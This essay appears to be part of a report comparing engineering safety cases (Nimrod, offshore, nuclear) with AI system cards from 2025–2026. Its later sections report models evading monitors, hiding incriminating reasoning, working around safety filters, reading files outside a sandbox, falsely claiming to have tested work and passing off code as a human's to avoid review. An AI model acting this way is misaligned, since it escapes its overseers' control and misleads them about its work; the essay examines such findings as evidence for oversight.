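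After the crash, the Nimrod got a second safety case. Consultants' fees for it were more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

### Which faults came from writing for an approver

Some of the people who prepared the Nimrod safety case were bad at it, and a team that can't judge the risk of fire will misjudge it for any reader. But if the same people had been writing only for the engineers who maintained the aircraft, not an approver, they would have had no reason to hide how many hazards were still unresolved. The engineers would have needed to know which hazards to work on.

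| Fault | Likely with engineers as the only readers? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of fact and analysis, rushed work | Yes | Competence and time |
| A fairly junior manager with too little supervision | Yes | Management |
| H73 rated "Tolerable" without a sound basis | Probably | Competence, and the belief that the aircraft was safe |
| Silence about the number of open hazards | No | Writing for an approver |
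| No part for the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base, few of whom knew the safety case existed | No | Writing for an approver |
| Sign-off of unread reports | No | Approval as a formality |

On this reading, poor competence explains why BAE and the ministry misjudged the fire risk, and writing for an approver helps explain why nobody corrected the mistake. Engineers at the base knew the aircraft best and might have caught it, though the Nimrod had leaked fuel since the 1970s and people had stopped finding this alarming, so they might also have missed it.

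The document did not serve its approvers either. Haddon-Cave faulted the project team for failing to read BAE's reports carefully, which implies that a careful reader could have found the open hazards. The detailed reports apparently gave a more accurate picture than the presentation, but the approvers relied on the presentation.

The review also lists twelve faults of military safety cases in general, which Haddon-Cave repeated to the nuclear industry in a speech. As Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes them, seven have a lot to do with who approves or pays for the document:

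- Consultants made safety cases long, partly to justify their invoices and give the report a "thud factor".
- Project teams routinely outsourced the writing to people who might never have seen the aircraft.
- Those who operated and maintained the equipment contributed little.
- Authors wrote for compliance only, and tended to give the answer the customer wanted.
- They argued that the equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.
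- Auditors checked the process and not the substance.
- The finished document sat on a shelf.

Four other faults are mostly failures of judgment. Writers gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, ignored the effects of age, dug through decades-old design papers for little benefit, and spent sums out of proportion to the risk. The last fault, obscure language, could come from either source.

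Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, had heard much the same at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. So the problem existed before 2006 and outside the armed forces. Habit and a paying customer were enough to cause it, even without the fear of lawsuits that shaped the wording at General Motors.

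### Leveson's objection and Wilkinson's reply

Haddon-Cave blamed bad practice and called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, went further in a 2011 paper, arguing that the format itself makes errors more likely through confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

Confirmation bias can arise whenever the author looks for evidence to support a claim of safety. An author arguing that an aircraft is safe can easily cite thirty years of successful flying, but has to make a deliberate effort to include a history of fuel leaks. Leveson thought that safety engineers add value by trying to show that the system is unsafe. The designers already believe in their design, so a second group looking for reasons to agree with them will find little new.

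She also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". She contrasted them with American nuclear submarines, which follow strict prescriptive rules.

Peter Wilkinson's reply to *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, written in 2011 and revised in 2014, disputes most of this. Wilkinson was defending his own work, since he had helped develop Britain's offshore safety case rules as a regulator in the 1990s. He noted that Leveson gave no source for the accident rates and that published North Sea figures did not support them. He thought the submarines were a poor comparison because one navy runs a few classes of similar vessels, while dozens of companies run offshore platforms that differ in design and risk. No regulator, he argued, could write detailed rules for all of those platforms. He also thought she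 relied too heavily on the Nimrod case, which he considered a seriously flawed version of the safety case system.

Wilkinson accepted that confirmation bias is a real danger, but replied that British and Australian offshore regulators rigorously challenge each safety case and that Leveson had neglected their role.

His argument about accident rates is the stronger one, although his figures can't settle the dispute. They begin in the late 1990s, several years after offshore safety cases became compulsory, so they don't show what changed when the requirement came in. His answer on confirmation bias depends on how good the regulator is. The Nimrod had two sets of reviewers, and neither read the reports properly. A regulator also receives the argument after its author has chosen the evidence, so it has to notice what is missing.

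Tim Kelly, who did much to develop the diagrams many engineers now use to present safety cases, described a similar failing. One of the traps he identified is the "apologetic" safety case, in which the author admits that something doesn't quite work as intended and then explains why that is acceptable. By the time the case is written, redesigning the system would cost too much, so the author has to find an explanation. Kelly also noticed that organizations often have people who can build a safety argument but lack people who can find the flaws in one.

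Kelly and his colleague John McDermid proposed a modest change to the top claim, from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled". The safety case would also show where further work was needed to make the risk acceptable. Haddon-Cave shared their concern and recommended renaming the documents "Risk Cases". These changes would give engineers a place to record hazards that still need work. BAE would have found it harder to present the Nimrod work as complete if the format had required a list of what remained to be done. The changes would not remove confirmation bias, since an author can be just as eager to prove that the risks are controlled.

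### What the evidence from six industries shows

Leveson and Wilkinson did agree that hardly anyone had rigorously studied whether safety cases work. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reached the same conclusion after reviewing the use of safety cases in British car manufacturing, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Industries had adopted them on "face validity", because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it unstated.

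The evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents is mixed. A 2006 evaluation of Britain's rules for major chemical hazards, which require a kind of safety case, found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. Makers of civil aircraft don't have to produce safety cases, and flying is extremely safe, though the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that aviation's system can fail too. But serious train accidents in Britain kept declining through the upheaval of privatization, when the railways introduced safety cases. A 2010 study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand found that people in the industry still considered safety cases the most effective approach, despite poor execution.

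None of this evidence is strong. Major accidents are rare, and the railways changed in so many ways at once that nobody can isolate the effect of one document. Sujan and colleagues also relied on quick literature reviews by experts in each industry over three months in 2011. Some of those experts had spent their careers on safety cases, but if that biased them, it should have made their conclusions more favorable to safety cases.

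Companies in several industries wrote safety documents mainly to show compliance. Some carmakers produced bulky files that did little more than satisfy the letter of an international standard. Petrochemical companies wrote reports of several hundred pages, and there was a danger that a consultant would supply a standard text without making the operator think about its own plant.

The best evidence for safety cases concerns the process of writing them rather than the finished text. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the idea that the offshore rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before they prepared a safety case. If the benefit comes from doing this work, a company that pays someone else to write the document loses most of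 it, even if the document is excellent.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, warned of an "impending crisis" of legitimacy. All three worked at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the basis for modern safety cases, and Habli had also worked on the six-industry review. They observed that researchers had spent two decades on notation, software tools and formal logic, while almost nobody had tested whether safety cases made anything safer. The main study of effectiveness, by David Rinehart and colleagues for NASA, drew only on published literature and interviews.

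They thought researchers should ask whether a safety case does better than the alternatives, and by what mechanism. Comparing it with doing nothing would not be enough, because a safety case always changes something, if only by taking money from other safety work. They sketched a study that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the standard records for aircraft software. Researchers would check whether engineers came to understand the hazards better, then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

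Habli and colleagues predicted that such a study would find that a more rigorous argument makes very little difference for the wheel brakes of an ordinary piloted airliner. They expected it to reduce accidents and near misses for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the ground by itself. Engineers already know how brakes fail, so following good rules may be enough, but with a new kind of system they have to reason from the beginning. AI models are closer to the second case. Safety cases may therefore help more with AI than their record elsewhere suggests, though Habli and colleagues had not tested their prediction.

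### Safety clutter and probative blindness

Drew Rae, a safety scientist in Australia, has studied with colleagues why organizations keep doing safety work that doesn't help. *Safety clutter* (2018), which he wrote with Provan and others, defines the term as procedures, documents and activities that are carried out in the name of safety but do nothing to make the actual work safer.

They described three ways in which clutter builds up. Organizations duplicate work, for instance by asking for the same hazard on two forms. They also generalize, so that a rule written for one dangerous job comes to cover every job, and over-specify, adding detail that the people doing the work don't need. All three persist because adding a safety measure is much easier than removing one. Managers look responsible when they add a form after an accident, but they may be blamed for the next accident if they abolish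 one.

The paper argues largely from examples, so it explains the mechanism better than it measures the size of the effect. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) gives some figures for offshore oil. Thompson and Taylor, both consultants, describe safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages that sit on the shelf and mean little to the people working on the platform. Between 1992 and 2015, the number of separate regulations governing these documents grew from 17 to 41. The consultants saw no sign that anyone had thoroughly reviewed whether the existing ones helped to prevent major accidents.

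Thompson and Taylor trace much of the length of safety cases to a requirement that each one be self-contained. The regulator's specialists in electrical systems, wells, corrosion, diving and many other subjects each need enough detail to judge their own part. An electrical specialist, for example, might want studies of how the protective devices are set. Another rule requires the document to cover room temperature, rest rooms and lavatories. Each addition is reasonable for the specialist who wants it, but together they make it hard to find the explosion hazards the document is meant to address. Thompson and Taylor give no survey of how many platform workers read their safety case, so their account of its readers rests on professional experience.

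Clutter wastes time and attention. Probative blindness, which Rae and Rob Alexander described in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), is more dangerous because it makes people confident. Evidence is "probative" if it helps to prove something, and a safety activity is probatively blind if it reassures people but could not have revealed a problem.

Suppose one aircraft type in ten has a deadly flaw. If a review approves 98% of the sound types and 95% of the flawed ones, an approved type still has a 9.7% chance of being flawed. If the review approved only 30% of the flawed types, that chance would fall to 3.3%. Both reviews could produce equally thick reports, so a reader can tell them apart only by finding out how often the reviewers reject anything, or what result would have made them do so.

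The Nimrod safety case fits the description well. Its writers assumed the aircraft was safe, and the approvers signed without reading, so a flawed aircraft had about the same chance of approval as a sound one. Rae and Alexander also drew on accidents of this kind, which limits their evidence because accident files contain the cases in which safety work failed to reveal a danger and can't show how often similar work succeeds.

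A safety activity can become blind, meaning that its results no longer change anyone's mind, even if its method stays the same. A company might run a demanding test on its first product and act on the result. By the tenth product, the test still detects problems, but managers have fixed the launch date before it begins and staff have a standard explanation ready for a bad score.

### Risk registers in use

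The Nimrod hazard list was in effect a risk register, and it shows that a register can record the right risk and still fail. Hazard H73 was on the list for years with a number and a status, but no one had both the knowledge and the duty to resolve it before the safety case was signed off. The project team finally closed it by giving it a less severe rating, which is much less work than modifying an aircraft.

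British hospitals also have to keep risk registers. Sujan and colleagues note that hospitals don't normally have to show that they have reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and that improvement teams largely decide for themselves which risks to address. A hospital can therefore comply fully while the same serious risk stays on its register for years.

A risk register can also do harm when people rely on it. The 2017 edition of Britain's National Risk Register put an influenza pandemic among the gravest risks, and estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 in the United Kingdom. The public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had concentrated on influenza, the higher-rated risk, and using a single worst-case scenario for each risk left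 little room to say how uncertain the rating was.

On many building sites, workers fill in a short card before each task, listing the hazards and what they will do about them. These cards, often called a "Take 5", are a smaller form of written risk assessment than a register. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022) reports a field trial in which Havinga, Shire and Rae followed a large construction project through periods when the cards were compulsory, optional and banned. They interviewed workers and watched them at work.

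They found no evidence that the cards improved planning, made workers more careful, or taught workers or managers about hazards. Some workers thought the cards helped, but mostly other people, such as beginners. The cards did leave a record that an auditor could check and that might deflect blame after an accident, which would explain why companies keep them.

The trial covered only one project, and serious accidents were too rare for it to measure. A card that a worker completes in a few minutes also differs from a register that managers review every quarter. But both have the same weakness if filling in an entry counts as doing the safety work. An auditor can spot a missing entry immediately but needs much more knowledge to recognize that a completed entry changed nothing.

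### Making nuclear safety cases usable

Britain's nuclear regulator has tried to fix the safety case by changing its main audience. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance to inspectors, defines the primary purpose as giving the organization that runs a plant the information it needs to manage the plant safely, and puts obtaining the regulator's permission second. A safety case should be "understandable and useable", and the people directly responsible for safety should clearly own it. The guidance includes an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case.

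This goes back to Lord Cullen's report on the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, in which 167 people died on a North Sea oil platform. He thought a safety case should first assure the operator itself that its activities were safe, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator.

The most practical change is that the operator has to identify everything that must be true at the plant for the argument to hold, such as temperature limits, inspection schedules and required staff actions. The regulator calls these implementable requirements. The operator has to record them so that someone can trace each one from the document to the plant.

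Suppose an analysis shows that a tank will not overheat because an operator will close a valve within ten minutes of an alarm. In a document written only for approval, that claim can remain a step in a calculation. Under the guidance it becomes a requirement, so the control room needs an instruction to close the valve, staff have to practise doing it within ten minutes, and somebody has to test the alarm. An inspector can then check this in the control room. If staff take fifteen minutes, both the regulator and the engineers know which step of the argument has failed.

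A limit on a real plant serves both readers with the same words, because the person who must respect it can use it and an inspector can easily verify it. Doubts are harder to write this way. Uncertainty about how a steel ages may matter more than any temperature limit, but it becomes a requirement only if someone turns it into an inspection or an experiment. The guidance asks operators to identify and justify where they fall short of good practice, which helps more with known gaps than with unknown ones.

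The regulator leaves the format and level of detail to the operator, so the guidance depends heavily on inspectors who can recognize a usable document. Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of working in an industry that, according to Sujan and colleagues, has long experience of safety cases, has detailed published principles for judging them and changes more slowly than other industries. Even so, the regulator had found common shortcomings in every quality it wanted safety cases to have, from intelligibility to balance.

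No one knows whether the guidance has made plants safer. The lack of testing that Habli and colleagues describe extends to nuclear power, and serious nuclear accidents are so rare in Britain that a good record proves little about a document. The closest comparison, from military aviation, is discouraging. After the Nimrod review, the Ministry of Defence set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, whose guidance also makes the operator responsible for the safety case. In its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the regulator reports that its audits found safety cases poorly defined and poorly understood. Too often, they still stored evidence without coherently connecting it to the claim of safety.

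The nuclear regulator could test its approach without waiting for accidents. Inspectors could pick fifty requirements at random from a plant's safety case and count how many are in force there. They could then ask the staff on shift to find the limits that apply to their equipment. Repeating this at plants with older and newer safety cases would show whether the newer ones are easier to use.

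## What a safety researcher can check in a published system card

A safety researcher who doubts a claim in a system card has only the card and, if the model is on sale, the version customers get. The developer keeps the test logs, the unfiltered model and often the test questions. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can check a claim in a safety case by going to the control room. In autumn 2026 the large developers published plenty of results, including unflattering ones, but it's harder to learn why they considered those results good enough for release.

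### Cards from autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards two days apart in September. Anthropic's card covers two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters, is for vetted organizations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for hacking. The word count for Astra's card comes from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turned 28 system cards from nine developers into trading cards.

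| | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Length | About 210 pages | About 28,000 words |
| Dangers covered include | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment, hacking, manipulation | Hacking, misalignment, jailbreaks, harm to users under 18 |
| Examples of tests | Automated audit of behavior; monitoring of the model's use inside the company | Simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks; attack prompts, half from an attacker model kept out of training |
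| Results against release | More undesirable answers to harmful requests; less honest under pressure; read files outside its sandbox in a partner's test | Critical hacking ability; harder to monitor than the previous model; evaded some monitors when told to |
| From results to release | Judges the model below the next weapons threshold, "with some uncertainty"; keeps the earlier biological safeguards | Accepts the Critical rating; adds monitoring, encryption and alignment tests that can block internal use |
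| Later changes | No change log on publication | Six entries in September, including corrected scores |

Both companies volunteer unfavorable evidence about their own models. Anthropic counts Mythos 5.1 among its best models at completing covert side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It also reports that its monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of cases. A researcher needs to know the total to interpret that percentage, because 0.01% of ten million completions would still be a thousand.

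In October, Google released the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on its new model. The report's contents list shows a fixed order for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: threat modeling, assessment against two kinds of threshold, further tests, outside testing, a check for deliberate underperformance, and a conclusion. The main thresholds are "critical capability levels", which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes countermeasures. A fixed order lets both regulators and engineers see at once if a step is missing. Elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out everything the model can do, is often the main source of uncertainty, but the general section on it takes up about a page, compared with five for the threshold assessment of these risks alone.

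xAI's card for Grok 4.6, from August, illustrates a problem with comparing developers. xAI measures dishonesty with its own "rectified" version of the MASK benchmark, while the Mythos 5.1 card has a section on MASK with no such label. Anyone can download MASK's public questions and put them to either model, which makes this one of the easier claims to check. But a researcher would need xAI's modifications to reproduce its score, and she shouldn't rank the two companies by their published figures until she has confirmed that they ran the same test.

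### From a biology exercise to "below the threshold"

In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model could not yet replace world-leading weapons specialists. The model therefore did not reach CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from the system card.

Participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Fifteen working days is about 120 hours, so if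 the teams used all 16 hours, the graders' estimate implies that the model made them seven or eight times faster.

Other results were more reassuring. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated small variations on existing work.

An outside biologist can judge whether a bacteriophage scenario is a reasonable proxy for weapons work. She could also run a similar scenario, since organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). To check the 3 out of 10 figure, she would need the submissions and the grading rules. The figures on time saved are harder to verify, because both the participants and the graders were guessing how the work would have gone without the model.

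Readers have to take the last step, Anthropic's weighing of the evidence, almost entirely on trust. The speed of the work suggests that the model is a strong substitute for expertise, the low feasibility scores suggest that it isn't, and Anthropic decided which mattered more. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher score would have triggered the threshold. If Anthropic had set that score beforehand, readers could tell whether the model came close, as it would have with a threshold of 4, or fell well short, as with 8. Mowshowitz also doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

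Earlier cards show how the judgment developed. In June, Anthropic called the judgment "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for previous models, and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic had dropped the words "significantly help" from its test for CB-2 only two weeks earlier, so Mythos 5 may well have crossed the old threshold. This isn't certain, because the June statement doesn't specify novel weapons, and the old test concerned moderately resourced teams. But the statement is better evidence than the timing alone that the May rewording was more than a clarification, and anyone can find it by comparing the two documents.

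Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, a doubling of the rate of progress, has a similar gap. In its April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model's gains were above the earlier trend but attributed them to factors other than AI speeding up the research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any prior model. Outsiders could see the trend, but only Anthropic could determine its cause.

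By November, readers had an outside figure for comparison from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cited this estimate in rejecting Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold of 2. METR's figure and Anthropic's threshold may not measure quite the same thing, since Anthropic counts overall progress in capabilities, but the estimate is close enough to the threshold that Anthropic should address it directly.

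### From fewer flags to "better aligned"

OpenAI claims in the Astra card that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One piece of evidence is a simulation on internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior. The tasks are OpenAI's own, so nobody outside the company can rerun them.

Even if the count is right, fewer flags could mean less misbehavior or a monitor that misses more of it. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80% of cases, which gave 80 flags, while Astra got 40. If the monitor still caught 80% for Astra, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If it caught 40%, Astra misbehaved 100 times, the same as Sol.

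OpenAI gives a reason to worry about this in the same overview. It reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. The monitors' catch rate on ordinary coding work probably hasn't fallen by half, so Astra has likely improved. But the overview doesn't give a catch rate for either model, and a reader needs both to know how much Astra improved.

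On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI revised the alignment section to explain which tests it had built after training, and how a "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to the training and to the Hugging Face break-in. A researcher needs this information to interpret the score, because a model trained on something like the test will do well on it. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The revision made the card more useful to engineers, though slightly less flattering to the company.

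Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's other claims more easily. Gray Swan, a security company, worked with OpenAI on tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Anyone with an account can also try to jailbreak Astra. However, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in production. A customer who fails to jailbreak the model won't know whether its training or a filter stopped her.

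### What systematic reviews have found

Complaints about missing steps like the one in the biology claim date back to at least June 2025, when Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. In the dangerous-capability reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the models' results often looked strong to him, and the companies usually didn't explain why those results showed that a model was safe, especially for biology and hacking. He also thought the testers were failing to draw out the models' full abilities and that outsiders couldn't tell how badly. This was one critic's reading, not a scored study, but Mowshowitz was asking much the same question about a new model 17 months later.

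STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025, tries to turn such complaints into a checklist. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and began with chemical and biological tests. A developer that follows STREAM reports how a test relates to a real threat, how it graded the answers, how it drew out the model's abilities, how people did on the same test, and how the results informed its conclusion. The Mythos 5.2 excerpts only half cover that last item, because readers can't tell which result would have changed the conclusion. STREAM assesses the reporting, not the test, so a developer could follow it with a poor test, but readers would have enough detail to notice.

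The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, is broader and scores companies on 100 indicators, including training data, computing power, risks, and how people use the models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before, though new indicators and companies may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google landed in the middle, and xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. The index is a poor guide to safety arguments because IBM, for example, could earn points for describing its training data without helping anyone judge whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

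In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi observed that such documents create public accountability for a model even when the evidence most critical to the decision stays inside the company. This fits both claims traced here, since the companies published the results, but a skeptic would also want the graders' sheets and the monitor's catch rate.

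### Before and after SB 53

Disclosure has become more prompt in at least one prominent case. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite having promised governments at a summit in Seoul that it would disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that a spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April, but it still hadn't appeared a week later. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect.

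Some passages in the new cards seem to be there because of the law. Anthropic's cards of April, June and September 2026 all give basic facts that SB 53 requires, such as Claude's text-only output, its usage policy and a way to reach support, in nearly the same words. They also name the Irish subsidiary that counts as the provider in Europe. This boilerplate takes up about two pages and does no harm. In the September card, Anthropic adds that it engages outside evaluators as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document that sets out how it meets California's law and the EU Code.

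The length of Anthropic's cards has not followed this pattern. The Opus 4.5 card, from November 2025, was already about 150 pages long. The Mythos Preview card was about 245 pages in April 2026, and the Mythos 5 card was more than 310 in June. The Mythos 5.1 card that followed was shorter, at about 210. Anthropic was writing long cards before the law required any, and the later changes in length probably have more to do with the models than with the law.

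The data can't show that SB 53 caused any improvement. Google published a card and a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro before January 2026, perhaps because it was preparing for the law, signed in September 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had started in August 2025. Models also became more dangerous, which gave companies more to report, and the Hugging Face break-in raised public interest in what companies left out.

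Researchers could get closer to an answer by hiding the dates on cards from before and after January 2026 and having raters score them against STREAM. They would then compare large developers with those below the $500 million revenue line, which have to publish only the basic facts. If the large developers improved more, the law would be a plausible cause. Even then, it would be hard to separate California's influence from the EU's, because the EU's strictest duties apply to many of the same companies.

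### Old evidence for new models

A card describes a model at one point in time, and developers often reuse its evidence for the next model. In February 2026, for example, Google relied on Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations for the Deep Think update, which scored much higher.

If Google was right that both used the same underlying model, the update wouldn't have given the model new knowledge of chemistry or hacking, but a reasoning mode can change how well a model uses what it knows. The older evaluations are good evidence only if Google ran them with about as much reasoning as Deep Think uses. A researcher would want to know how much reasoning they used, and to see a few of the dangerous-capability tests repeated on the updated mode to find out whether those scores had risen too. Google later mentioned further evaluations, which suggests that it had some of this information and could have added it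 to the card.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that model cards "may be updated from time-to-time", for example with new evaluations when a model improves. This wording left Google free not to update them. SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" model, but the developer makes the first judgment of what counts as substantial.

Reusing evidence can be legitimate if the developer states the argument for doing so. In July, Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. A reader can challenge each of these premises separately. Google gave readers of its Gemini 3 Pro evaluations no comparable argument for Deep Think.

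The Opus 5 argument also shows how borrowed evidence can go out of date. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low because incidents in hacking tests had made the company less certain. That change made one premise of the July argument outdated. A developer that bases one card on another has to carry such changes over to the card that relies on them, much as Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to withdraw a finding when its assumptions fail.

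### Corrections

Anthropic made a simpler error with the same rating in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026. It wrote in the executive summary that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low", but in Section 2.4, which contains the assessment, it rated the alignment risk very low. On 25 June, Anthropic changed the summary to match and recorded the correction in the change log.

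The wrong risk rating in the summary looks like ordinary carelessness in a document of more than 300 pages, not defensive writing, because it made the model look riskier than Anthropic believed it to be. An attentive reader could have caught it from the word "remains", which implied no change from the April card, where the same risk was rated very low. But many people read only the summary, and for 16 days a regulator who copied its rating into a table comparing companies would have copied the wrong one.

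Other change logs contain errors of several kinds.

| Card | Date of change | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | The model had trained on the public test questions of a reasoning benchmark as well as the public training questions, though not on the set used for the score |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | A restated promise about "all future models" became one about "all future frontier models" |
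| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 April 2026 | Removed a quotation that came from a different model; updated an outside reviewer's findings |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 11 June 2026 | Rewrote the description of a safeguard that had changed since release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 September 2026 | Corrected scores on a health benchmark after a misconfigured test |

The correction for Opus 4.5 matters most to a researcher who interprets scores, because training on a benchmark's questions can raise a model's score without making it more capable. Anthropic said the reported numbers came from questions it had not used in training. The one word added to the Opus 4.6 card matters more to a regulator. Anthropic said it added the word to restore the exact wording of an earlier commitment. Critics were accusing OpenAI that month of breaking a promise over one line in its framework, so a company had good reason to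 restate its promises precisely.

A change log is very useful to outsiders, who can use it to see which figures to distrust in anything written about the model in its first weeks. Comparing versions also lets them establish what the summary of the Fable 5 card used to claim. A developer that silently replaced the file would look more careful but be harder to check. OpenAI also uses its log for Astra to announce products. On 29 September, the company added an appendix on "dots", with a log entry describing them in terms that neither a regulator nor an engineer needed: "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything".

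### Do long cards help?

A long card has room for findings that an editor would cut from a short one. In one test, Mythos 5.1 exploited a software vulnerability to read files outside its sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but still reported it. An engineer who builds sandboxes will care more about it than about most of the benchmark scores.

The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives five examples of the model's shortcomings as a researcher. In one, it claimed to have tested its work end to end when it hadn't. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic presents the examples as signs that the model can't yet replace Anthropic's staff. An engineer can also read them as warnings that the model can mislead its reviewers, but only because Anthropic published the examples as well as its conclusion.

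In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted Google's brief overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests with Anthropic's "150 page book" and clearly preferred the book. But he complained that both companies described tests and then withheld the results, so a longer document doesn't necessarily disclose more.

The case against long cards is that they may give very little space to the step a skeptic most wants to examine. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the chemical and biological evaluations run for about 15 pages, and the conclusions drawn from them take up about one. General capabilities get about 40 pages, and the model's welfare gets about 27. A reader with an hour to spare is more likely to come away with the benchmark scores than with the reasoning behind the weapons threshold.

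Even devoted readers of system cards have started to skim them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, has a section headed "Another Week Another Giant System Card", and its writer planned to gloss over material that had changed little since the last few cards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a later review on the same forum, also concentrates on areas of change. This is a sensible use of time, but readers who do it are likely to miss a danger that grows a little with each model, because no single card contains a change large enough to notice. Few people also reread repeated passages to check whether they are still true.

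The second review suggests that confused readers ask Fable, Opus or Sol. An AI model can search 210 pages in seconds and compare them with the previous card, which considerably weakens the objection to length. If asked, it would probably have found the mismatch between "low" and "very low". However, the reader then depends on an AI company's product to check an AI company's claims, so for an Anthropic card it would be better to ask a rival's model as well.

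## What Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers found

Outside readers can check some of a system card's claims, but they can seldom tell whether writing the card changed anything inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped write Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, recalled that the work showed staff where the safeguards were weakest and made them reluctant to grant exemptions they would have to explain in the next update.

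The reluctance depends on having a reader, but staff could find weak points by writing a report that nobody else ever saw, much as some oil companies first thought carefully about their platforms when they had to prepare a safety case. It's hard to judge how large either benefit was. Karnofsky was defending a new policy built around similar reports, so he had reasons to think well of this one. Engineers who had to work under the report but hadn't written it would be more reliable sources.

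Karnofsky also worked on *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's policy might later impose. They say that drafting it and working through the reviews led Anthropic to change some of its practices and revise its threat models, its accounts of how a model might cause a catastrophe. The pilot came too late to affect the release of the models it assessed. Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft on 20 August, three months after releasing Claude Opus 4, and published the report in late October.

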